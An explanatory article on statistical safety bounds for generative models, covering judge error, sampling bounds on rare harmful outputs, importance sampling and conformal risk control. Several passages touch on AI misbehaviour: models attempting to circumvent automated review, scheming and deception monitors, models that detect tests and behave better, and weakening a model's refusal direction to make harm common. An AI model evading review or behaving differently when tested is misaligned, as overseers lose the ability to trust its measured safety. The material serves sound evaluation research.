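# Statistical safety guarantees for generative models: conformal prediction, rejection sampling, best-of-N selection and risk control

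## What does a guarantee about a model's output distribution say?

A generative model produces text, images or code in response to a request, usually by sampling at random from an enormous range of possible outputs. A statistical safety guarantee is a mathematical bound on how often those outputs are harmful or wrong, so it does not certify any individual output. Among the methods behind these guarantees, conformal prediction and risk control use labelled examples to set a threshold, rejection sampling discards unacceptable candidates, and best-of-N selection generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

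### From one answer to a distribution of answers

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x, the probabilities p(y|x) of all possible answers y make up the model's output distribution. The same prompt will therefore generally produce a different answer each time, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the answer as a random variable.

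Some of the possible answers are harmful. They form the unsafe set, U, and the model's risk on a prompt is the total probability of the answers in that set:

p(U|x) = Σ p(y|x), summed over all y in U.

Nobody can compute this sum by brute force, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 answers of 200 tokens, and there is no list of the harmful ones. U also changes with the prompt. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of advice to give salty broth, which could harm a sick one-week-old baby.

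A single answer reveals little about the risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models with safety training. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When its answers were sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them, though for some of these requests the chance of a harmful answer on any one draw may be as low as one in ten thousand. For another model, Phi-4, the share of requests rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) points out that two models may refuse the same prompt and still differ widely in the total probability they give to harmful answers.

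A model's output distribution also depends on its decoding settings, so a bound for one setting does not carry over to another. One such setting is temperature, which makes improbable tokens more or less likely. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model and prompt produced no harmful samples at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0.

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient what dose of a drug to take. The claim that this answer is harmless concerns one output and is already true or false. A guarantee that at most 1% of the chatbot's answers are harmful describes the process that generates them, so it can hold even if this patient's answer is harmful. The number of harmful outputs also depends on the number of queries. Angell and colleagues calculate that a model with a one-in-a-million risk per query produces an average of one harmful output a day if it receives a million queries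 a day. At the 1% limit, a chatbot that gives 10,000 answers a day produces an average of 100 harmful ones.

### Five questions for a promise of 1%

Take a medical chatbot whose maker promises harmful advice in at most 1% of cases. The 1% is the target level, α, the highest risk that the user has called acceptable. As it stands the promise is too vague to be true or false. Five questions make it definite:

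1. Which event does the bound cover?
2. Who or what judges whether that event has happened?
3. Over what does the probability run: repeated answers to one prompt, different prompts, different sets of calibration data?
4. With what confidence does the bound hold?
5. Which assumptions does it need?

The choice of event can change the number a great deal. Draelos and colleagues had physicians judge 888 answers from four chatbots of late 2024, and counted an answer as unsafe if acting on it could harm the patient. The rates ran from 5% to 13%. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, counted missing advice as well. Across 24 AI systems they found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A maker who counted only bad recommendations could report a far lower figure for the same chatbot. (Both studies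 measured frequencies on a fixed collection of questions, which is less than a bound on future ones.)

As for the judge, there is a true criterion, whether the advice would harm the patient, and there is a proxy that applies the label in practice: a physician, a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or another language model. Harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every bound is relative to the chosen test, as Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, acknowledge for their own method. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, write the link between the two as an equation. Let TPR be the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Then

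judged failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate.

If the judge flags half of the harmful answers and none of the harmless ones, a chatbot with a judged harm rate of 1% has a true harm rate of 2%. If the judge flags every harmful answer but also 2% of the harmless ones, every chatbot has a judged harm rate of at least 2%, even one that never gives a harmful answer.

The reliability of such judges seems to depend on the task. The automatic grader of Wu and colleagues matches a model's recommendations against a list that specialists have already rated, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.80 against 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different language models, each fairly consistent with itself, showed almost no agreement with one another on absolute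 scores (about 0.04 on a similar scale). Scoring an answer from scratch is probably harder than matching it against a rated list.

### Three readings of the same 1%

Questions three and four distinguish between guarantees that sound alike. The table describes a chatbot that its maker has tuned on a calibration set, a collection of n labelled examples used to set a threshold before deployment. X is a random prompt and Y is the chatbot's answer.

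| Reading | Statement | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Average over prompts (marginal) | P(Y in U) ≤ 1% | Calibration set, prompt and answer |
| Bound for each prompt | P(Y in U, given X = x) ≤ 1% for every x | Calibration set and answer; the prompt stays fixed |
| Bound for 95% of calibration sets (high-probability) | P(risk of the deployed chatbot ≤ 1%) ≥ 95% | Prompt and answer within the risk; calibration set outside it |

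A guarantee that holds on average over prompts can protect some groups much less than others. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose predictions are right 95% of the time on average but never right for patients under 25. If the average risk is at most α, the risk for a group that makes up a share g of the population can be as high as α/g. If 4% of the chatbot's users are pregnant, up to a quarter of the answers to them could be harmful without violating the 1% guarantee, and for a group that makes up 1% of users, every answer could be harmful.

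A patient would rather have the bound for each prompt, but labelled examples can't provide that without assumptions about how risk varies between prompts. Most prompts never occur in the calibration set, so the data can't rule out that the chatbot fails on a particular one. For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that a method with such a guarantee must give intervals of infinite expected length, except at inputs that recur with positive probability. Similarly, a chatbot would have to decline to answer almost every prompt. It hardly helps to require the bound only for every possible group of at least 10% of patients. An overall risk of 0.1% would be enough, since 0.1% divided by 10% is 1%, and they prove that essentially no less demanding approach will work. Groups that the maker names in advance are easier, because each can have its own calibration data.

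Someone who can query the model on one fixed prompt as often as they like can bound the risk for that prompt alone, as Nazeri and colleagues do. BEAVER, a program by Wadhwa and colleagues, works through the tree of possible answers from the most probable downwards and adds up their probabilities. Its upper and lower bounds involve no sampling error, so they need no confidence level, but they hold only for that prompt in that wording. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4's risk on one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, and that the worst of 25 innocent rewordings raised it to 19%. To cover a population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues run BEAVER on a random sample and compute a confidence interval for the share of prompts that are risky, which is again an average over prompts.

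The third reading deals with a different source of luck, the draw of the calibration set. Another set would have led to a slightly different threshold, and so to a chatbot with a slightly different risk. A marginal guarantee averages over these possible chatbots, although the maker deploys only one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that with a target success rate of 90% and 1,000 calibration examples, the rate the user gets typically lies between 88% and 92%, and that the range is wider with fewer examples. In principle, a marginal bound of 1% allows one calibration set in five to yield a chatbot with a risk of 5%, provided that the other four yield a risk of zero.

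Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, set a stricter requirement that the deployed system's risk be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. With δ at 5%, at least 95% of calibration sets must yield a chatbot that meets the 1% limit. The rest may yield a much worse one, and the maker cannot tell from the guarantee which kind of set it drew. Pregnant patients gain nothing from this extra confidence, because the risk is still an average over prompts.

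Readings that rest on calibration all assume exchangeability. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, define it as a joint probability that stays the same under any reordering of the cases. If someone shuffled the next patient's question in among the calibration questions, nobody could tell from its position which one was new. Independent draws from a single population satisfy this, and Bates and colleagues assume that stronger condition. Campos and colleagues consider exchangeability unrealistic for much of language generation, where each token depends on the ones before it. Treating a whole consultation as one case answers that objection, but the assumption still fails if a maker calibrates on questions from adults and then opens the chatbot to parents of newborns.

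### The ratio bound

Labelled examples are one source of guarantees. Another is a comparison with something safer. Let p be a reference distribution, the output distribution of a model or policy that the user trusts well enough, and let q be the distribution of the system that patients actually meet, both for the same prompt. Suppose that q(y) ≤ c·p(y) for every output y, with some constant c. Then, for any unsafe set U,

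q(U) = Σ q(y) ≤ Σ c·p(y), with both sums over the y in U,

and the last sum equals c·p(U).

If the reference gives harmful advice in 0.1% of draws on a prompt and c is 10, the chatbot gives it in at most 1% of draws on that prompt. This bounds the risk on each prompt, which calibration could not do, but the bound is only as good as the reference on that prompt. It also holds for every U at once, including kinds of harm nobody has thought of. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) rely on this in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* to avoid defining safety.

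A bound that holds for every U must also hold when U contains a single output, which gives q(y) ≤ c·p(y) again. The system therefore cannot give any answer more than c times its reference probability, even a brilliant answer that the reference would almost never produce. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation as inherent, since a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one.

Summing the inequality over all outputs shows that the probability that the system answers at all is at most c. A system that always answers therefore has c of at least 1, so the ratio bound can limit how much less safe it is than the reference but cannot show that it is safer.

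### Abstention

A system abstains when it gives no output or a fixed refusal instead of a generated answer. Most of the theory counts abstention as safe, so it lies outside U. A chatbot that always abstains therefore has zero risk on every prompt, meets every target level, and satisfies the ratio bound with c = 0. Kalai and colleagues call such a system safe by definition. It is also useless, so a safety bound means little without the abstention rate.

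When a chatbot declines some questions, its rate of harmful advice depends on whether we count all questions or only those it answers. If it answers 5% of questions and gives harmful advice on 1% of all questions, the guarantee holds, but one in five of its answers is harmful, which is the rate that matters to patients who get an answer.

In medicine, giving no advice may itself cause harm. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser who always recommends nothing and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for any AI system they tested. If U includes omissions, the maker has to count refusals as possible failures and cannot treat them as a safe fallback.

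### Five routes to a bound

Calibration uses labelled examples to choose a threshold, such as the score below which the chatbot doesn't answer. Rejection draws candidates until a verifier or filter (a test, a classifier or a judge model) accepts one, and the ratio bound holds with c equal to one divided by the filter's acceptance rate on that prompt. Selection by score returns the highest-scoring of N candidates, and c is at most N because an output can be returned only if at least one of the N draws produced it. With a trusted reference, the user picks c directly and the system withholds answers whose probability exceeds the cap. Agreement among models, as in consensus sampling, releases answers that several models would give with similar probability. In this case, c is the number of attempts the user allows, and the reference is the average of the safest models in the group, whichever those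 are.

Apart from calibration, these routes differ mainly in where c comes from. The ratio bound does not determine the other factor, p(U), so the risk remains unknown until someone measures p(U). The simplest way is to draw many outputs and count the harmful ones.

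## How small a rate of harmful output can sampling prove?

To estimate how often a model produces harmful output, a tester fixes the model, its decoding settings, the source of prompts and the judge, then draws n outputs independently and counts the number k that the judge labels harmful. The observed rate k/n is only an estimate, so a guarantee requires the highest true rate that is still plausible given that count.

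### From a count to a bound

If the true failure rate is p, the number of failures in n independent draws has a binomial distribution. The probability of seeing k or fewer is

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j draws out of n. The 95% upper bound that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934 is the value of p that makes this sum 5%. At any higher rate, a count as low as k would turn up less than 5% of the time. With no failures the sum shrinks to (1 − p)^n, which gives

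p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Nazeri and colleagues split the 5% between an upper and a lower bound, which changes the 3 to 3.7.

| Rate to rule out | Draws needed with no failure | Draws needed with one failure | Failures in a billion outputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 10 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1 million |
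| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 1,000 |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) reports that showing a failure rate below one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. Such a test is hard to pass, even for a model that is well within the limit. For a limit of one in a million, the test takes three million draws, and a model with a true rate of one in two million has only a 22% chance of producing no failures. To pass 95% of the time, a model needs a true rate of about one in 58 million.

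The bound is valid only if the tester fixed the system before seeing the outputs, so it fails for a threshold chosen from the same data. It also applies only to the rate of failures the judge flags, so the tester still needs the equation of Feng and colleagues to convert that rate into the rate of true failures.

Test prompts are often not independent, because test sets often contain families of similar prompts on which a model's results are correlated. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey sampling. If each family has m prompts and a within-family correlation of ρ, n prompts give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of n.

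The tester must also decide whether one draw is a prompt or a response. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, and Kaur computes an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% from those figures. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the interval is for the share of prompts that produced at least one such response. Users receive individual responses, and the card did not say how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

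### Exposure over repeated use

If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in T uses is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

At a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million uses and 95% over three million.

If n test outputs are all clean, the highest failure rate p that the test cannot rule out at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 5%. At that rate, the next n uses also have only a 5% chance of all being clean, so the test cannot rule out a 95% chance of at least one failure among them. To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester needs about 58 times as many clean outputs as there will be uses. A service that answers a million queries a day would need about 58 million clean test outputs to cover its first day.

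When prompts differ in risk, a developer may worry more about the worst prompt than about the average. Let F(τ) be the share of prompts whose risk is at most τ. The chance that at least one of T new prompts has risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)^T. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, and the formula reliably predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. The test was favourable because both parts came from a random split of the same set.

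### What a reported zero supports

Developers publish failure rates in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), reports attempts to circumvent an automated review in 0.0% of samples. Readers can't calculate a confidence interval from this percentage without the number of samples. If there were 100 samples and none contained an attempt, the true rate could be as high as 3%. With 1,000 such samples the limit is 0.3%, and with 100,000 it is 0.003%. Showing that the true rate is below 0.05%, and so would round to 0.0%, takes about 6,000 samples with no attempts.

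Reichherzer and colleagues quote two older results with their sample sizes. In the first, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained against scheming showed no case of a certain misbehaviour in 2,800 runs, which supports an upper bound on its rate of 0.11%, or about one in 930. In the second, from the o1 system card, a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 flagged responses, enough for a fairly narrow 95% interval of 0.15% to 0.20%.

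### When a clean result is weak evidence

The 3/n rule shows which rates a clean test excludes. Someone deciding whether to release a model may have a different question: how far should a clean red-team result, from a deliberate attempt to provoke harm, shift opinion between a dangerous model and an acceptable one? Kaur compares two hypotheses, a harm rate of p and a lower rate of r times p. The odds that the model is the dangerous one change by the factor

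Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n,

the probability of a clean test at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower. Take 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Λ is then 0.77, so even odds that the model is dangerous become 0.77 to 1.

For rare harms Λ is close to e^(−np(1 − r)), and Kaur's theorem follows from that. Fix the factor τ that a result must reach to count as informative, and the largest affordable number of trials, N_max. If

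p < −ln τ / (N_max (1 − r)),

no clean result within the budget is informative by that standard. With 100,000 trials, r at one half and τ at one half, the boundary lies at about 1.4 in 100,000. The theorem assumes roughly independent trials and a fixed rule for scoring outputs. A stricter rule that also flags borderline answers raises p and can lift a category of harm over the boundary.

A clean result below the boundary still carries some information. At a rate of one in 100,000, 100,000 clean trials lower even odds that the model is dangerous to 0.61 to 1, and they exclude every rate above 3 in 100,000. The theorem shows only that this falls short of τ, so the result's importance depends heavily on how strict τ is. Kaur derives τ from the harm of releasing a dangerous model relative to that of a needless delay. If the release is 100 times as harmful and the odds start even, τ is 0.01 and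 the boundary rises to about 9 in 100,000.

More skilful testing can achieve what a larger test set cannot. Suppose a red-team campaign would elicit harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign elicits none, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts with no harmful output, if dangerous models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%. However, a campaign of a hundred linked attempts counts as a single trial. The 90% figure also has to come from trying the campaign on a model known to be dangerous, and it is too high if the model under test detects the test and behaves better.

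### Borrowing failures from an unsafe model

Plain sampling is expensive because nearly every draw is harmless. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution in which harm is common, and then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues use a deliberately unsafe version of the model, q, and estimate the risk of the original, p, on a given prompt as

(1/k) Σ h(y) p(y)/q(y), summed over k answers y drawn from q,

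where h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original gives one particular harmful answer once in 100,000 draws and the unsafe version gives it once in 100. A thousand draws from the unsafe version then contain about ten copies, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimate comes out at one in 100,000. The original would need a million draws to produce ten copies.

To build the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues compare the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gives a direction associated with refusing, and they weaken the activations along it. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes erratic. They therefore mix some of the original's probabilities into those for each token, and can switch to the original after the first few tokens. They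 choose the strength of each adjustment by searching on 10% of the requests.

The estimates from 1,000 such draws mostly agreed with plain counts from 10,000. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 were enough for rates near one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain draws had found no harm, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at much lower rates. The estimate of one in a million for Phi-4's answers about xenophobic attitudes is about a hundred times below the range the comparison covered.

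The main danger is a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. For example, the original might sometimes apologise before complying, while the unsafe version complies at once. Most runs would then miss the apologetic answers and underestimate the risk, while an occasional run would include one with a huge weight and greatly overestimate it. The estimator is still unbiased because the errors cancel over many runs, but a tester usually has only one. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe a more obvious version for rare events among prompts, where searches for a triggering prompt often find none and return an estimate of zero. They argue that when underestimating is the worse mistake, an estimator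 that tends to overestimate may be better.

Yang and colleagues retrain the model to make the event common, with a penalty for straying from the original. They tested this method on events whose probabilities were known independently. For one family of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The models were small, with 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller one, with 128 samples per estimate, about one estimate in 20 was off by a factor of 16 or more.

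Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety fine-tuning. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities, then push further in the same direction, past the original model, until failures are frequent. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back to the fine-tuned model, assuming the logarithm of the rate keeps changing at the slope they measured. Of 41 estimates, 37 fell within a factor of three of direct counts. About 1,000 labelled outputs were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

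*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs without using an unsafe version of the model. The original model writes many answers in parallel, and a program periodically groups the unfinished answers by the model's internal activations. The program copies answers in groups with few and drops some from groups with many, adjusting the answers' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, the method's average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues.

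I would not read much into that gap.

The steered model in that comparison gave harmful answers on 0.4% to 2.3% of draws, about as often as the original, so it was hardly an unsafe version. The true rates, 0.25% to 3.8%, were also high enough that plain sampling did about as well with the same number of draws. For a much rarer event, a toxic continuation of a children's story (about 1.2 in 100,000), the best version of the grouping method needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling.

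These methods all produce estimates, and none can replace the 3/n bound without an assumption about where the harm lies. Suppose that p(y) ≤ c·q(y) for every answer y, which is the ratio bound with the unsafe version as the reference. Then n clean draws from q show that q(U) is at most 3/n, so p(U) is at most 3c/n. Since c is again at least 1, this bound is never tighter than the one from n clean draws from the original. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to test questions, mixes in draws from the original distribution to keep the weights bounded. If half of the draws come from the original, c can be as high as 2, and a limit of one in a million takes six million clean draws. The savings in the experiments come from assuming that the unsafe version produces harmful output wherever the original does.

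### Searching the tree of answers

Nazeri and colleagues search directly for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds a token. Their program repeatedly extends the partial answer with the highest combined score for its probability and how closely the model's activations resemble those for harmful text. When a judge flags a partial answer as harmful, the program adds that answer's probability to a running total and stops extending it, because the researchers count every continuation of a harmful text as harmful.

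The total includes only harmful answers the program has found, so it can never exceed the true risk, however poor the search. Like BEAVER's bounds, it needs no confidence level. In one test on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, Nazeri and colleagues allowed 1,000 generated tokens, enough for about 70 sampled answers. Sampling found no harmful answers and gave a range of 0 to 5.2% for the risk, while the search proved that the risk was at least 4 in ten million.

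Such a lower bound can prove that a model exceeds the permitted rate of harm, but not that it stays within it. If the bound is tiny, the search may have missed most of the harm. On a request for Wi-Fi hacking tools, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave a flagged answer in 10% of samples, from which the Clopper-Pearson method derives a lower bound of 2.7%. The search proved a lower bound of only about 6 in 10^16. The harm was probably spread over a great many long answers, each with a minute probability, so a search that adds them one at a time covers very little of it. To prove an upper bound, a program such as BEAVER has to account for the safe answers too. For a limit of one in a million, it would have to explore all but a millionth of the total probability.

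### Counting draws until the first failure

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study the time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, which is the position of the first unsafe answer when a model answers a prompt repeatedly. If the answers are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, the chance that the first t are all safe is (1 − p)^t, so p and the distribution of T determine each other. If p is one in 1,000, for example, the chance that the first 105 answers are all safe is about 90%. T is still defined when answers depend on one another, as when an attacker revises a prompt after each refusal.

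The aim is a lower bound L(x) for each prompt x such that T is at least L(x) for 90% of future prompts. A trained model predicts the bound from the prompt, and a calibration step corrects the predictions. But many prompts produce nothing unsafe within any practical number of draws. Davidov and colleagues adapt methods from medical research, where the same problem arises when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Each calibration prompt gets either no draws or enough to check its predicted bound, up to a cap. Prompts that need many draws are less likely to be selected, and those selected get proportionally more weight.

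The guarantee is a high-probability one, with some slack. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the share of prompts that meet their bound is at least 90% minus

√((2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / m),

where m is the number of calibration prompts and γ the largest weight that any of them can have. With 20,000 prompts and δ at 5%, the slack is about 3 percentage points if γ is 1 and about 18 if γ is 10. A small sampling budget forces large weights, so it weakens the promise.

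In the main experiment, a one-billion-parameter Llama model completed sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxicity. Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million responses and labeled them with an automatic classifier. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget tested, and the bounds grew with the budget. The cap kept every bound below 2,400 draws, so the method is better suited to flagging risky prompts and setting usage limits than to proving rates of one in a million. The 90% is also an average over prompts from the same source as the calibration prompts. If a maker picks the prompts with the highest bounds and waives other checks for them, the guarantee no longer covers that group.

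## How does calibration turn a score into a guarantee?

Calibration chooses a threshold from the same data used to evaluate it, so the bounds in the previous section do not apply. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, is one way to account for this choice. It rests on a simple argument about ranks.

### The rank argument

Suppose a model gives every possible diagnosis a probability for each patient. Its maker wants to turn these numbers into a list that contains the right diagnosis for at least 90% of patients, even if the probabilities are poor. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of the method, needs n labelled cases that played no part in training. Angelopoulos and Bates give the recipe in four steps:

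1. Define a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits case x badly. Here it can be one minus the model's probability for diagnosis y.
2. Compute the score of the correct diagnosis in each calibration case.
3. Take the kth smallest of these scores as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%.

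This works because the score of the new patient's correct diagnosis, though still unknown, can be ranked together with the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this uniform distribution of ranks as central to the method. The list contains the correct diagnosis exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, that is, when its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of this, called the coverage, is 90/100.

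Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. Without ties, the coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so it exceeds the required 1 − α by no more than 1/(n + 1).

The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model produces longer lists. If the scores are random noise, the list is a random selection of diagnoses, long enough to include the right one 90% of the time. Having too few calibration cases also makes the list longer. For 99% coverage, the maker needs at least 99 cases. With fewer, k is larger than n, so no calibration score is high enough to serve as the threshold and the list has to include every diagnosis.

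### Luck in the calibration set

The 90% is an average over calibration sets. For any one set, the coverage is the probability that a new score falls at or below that set's threshold. If the scores are continuous and the cases independent, we can replace each score with its percentile in the population without changing the order. The 99 percentiles then behave like numbers drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 90th smallest. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives the distribution of this coverage as Beta(k, n + 1 − k), which is Beta(90, 10) for n = 99 and k = 90.

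Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the variance of coverage across calibration sets is α(1 − α)/(n + 2) when (n + 1)α is a whole number. The standard deviation here is about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and 6% give coverage below 85%. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.3 points takes about 10,000 calibration cases.

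Checking the coverage on new patients adds another source of noise. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the exact distribution of the observed coverage for a test batch of any size. With 99 calibration cases and 100 new patients, its standard deviation is 4.2 points, so an observed coverage of 84% would be weak evidence of a fault.

### From coverage to losses

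Many failures come in degrees, whereas a list of diagnoses either contains the right one or doesn't. A program that outlines tumours in medical images may miss 5% of one tumour and half of another. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the rank argument to bounded losses, such as the fraction of a tumour missed, provided that a stricter threshold never increases the loss on any case. The tumour program meets this condition if a stricter threshold makes it mark more of the image. A chatbot that withholds low-scoring answers also meets it if the loss is 1 when a harmful answer reaches the user and 0 otherwise.

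Let L_i(λ) be the loss on calibration example i at threshold λ, between 0 and 1, with larger λ meaning stricter. The rule is to choose the least strict λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 is the worst loss the next case could have. The proof compares the chosen threshold, λ̂, with an ideal threshold, λ*, which is the least strict threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. The maker could compute λ* only by knowing the next case's losses as well.

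- λ* depends on the n + 1 cases as a group, and not on which of them is the new one. By exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ* is the group's average, which is at most α.
- The rule for λ̂ replaces the unknown loss with 1, which is never too low. Any threshold that satisfies the rule therefore also satisfies the condition for λ*, so λ̂ is at least as strict as λ*.
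- A stricter threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss at λ̂ is at most α too.

The proof also assumes that the strictest available threshold keeps every loss at or below α. Always abstaining does so for the chatbot.

If every loss is 0 or 1, with n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rule allows nine failures among the calibration cases. This puts the threshold at the 90th smallest score, as in conformal prediction. If the cases are independent and their losses don't jump at any threshold fixed in advance, the expected loss is also at least α − 2/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit on the average share of a polyp that the program missed and 1,000 images for calibration. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

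### Limiting the chance of a bad threshold

Bates and colleagues limit the risk to α for all but a share δ of calibration sets. They compute an upper bound on the risk at each threshold, which holds with probability 1 − δ for any single threshold. They then choose the least strict threshold for which the bound is below α both there and at every stricter threshold.

Trying many thresholds on the same data would normally invalidate such a bound, but it doesn't here because the risk never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Let λ₀ be the threshold at which the true risk is exactly α. Every threshold with a risk above α is less strict than λ₀, and the rule can choose one of those only if the bound at λ₀ is below α, the true risk there. The search can therefore fail only if this one bound fails, which happens with probability at most δ.

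*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) does not require the risk to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. For each threshold in a finite list of m, it tests the hypothesis that the risk is above α. The test computes a p-value, an upper limit on the probability of seeing losses as low as the observed ones if the hypothesis were true. A threshold passes when its p-value is small enough to reject the hypothesis.

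When many thresholds are tested, an unsafe one may pass by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, requires each of the m p-values to be at most δ/m. Each unsafe threshold then has at most a δ/m chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most δ. Fixed-sequence testing is often less conservative. The maker orders the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, usually from strictest to least strict, then tests each at the full level δ and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

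Either remedy gives a guarantee that covers all the passing thresholds at once, so the maker can use the same data to choose among them, for example by picking the one that lets the system answer the most questions. The method also works when a system has several settings to tune or several kinds of risk to limit.

With 999 calibration examples, each a success or a failure, and a risk limit of 1%, conformal risk control allows 9 failures, because it requires (failures + 1)/1,000 to be at most 1%. For a 95% guarantee at a fixed threshold, the exact binomial calculation allows 4. If the true risk were 1%, four or fewer failures would occur 2.9% of the time, which is within the 5% allowed, but five or fewer would occur 6.7% of the time.

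| Method | Failures allowed in 999 | Average true risk | Calibration sets that lead to a risk above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| Exact 95% bound | 4 | 0.5% | 3% |

The last two columns assume independent examples, continuous scores and a model risky enough that the maker uses the whole allowance. The extra confidence halves the average risk but requires the maker to withhold more answers. Fixed-sequence testing keeps the allowance at 4, while a Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds reduces it to 1.

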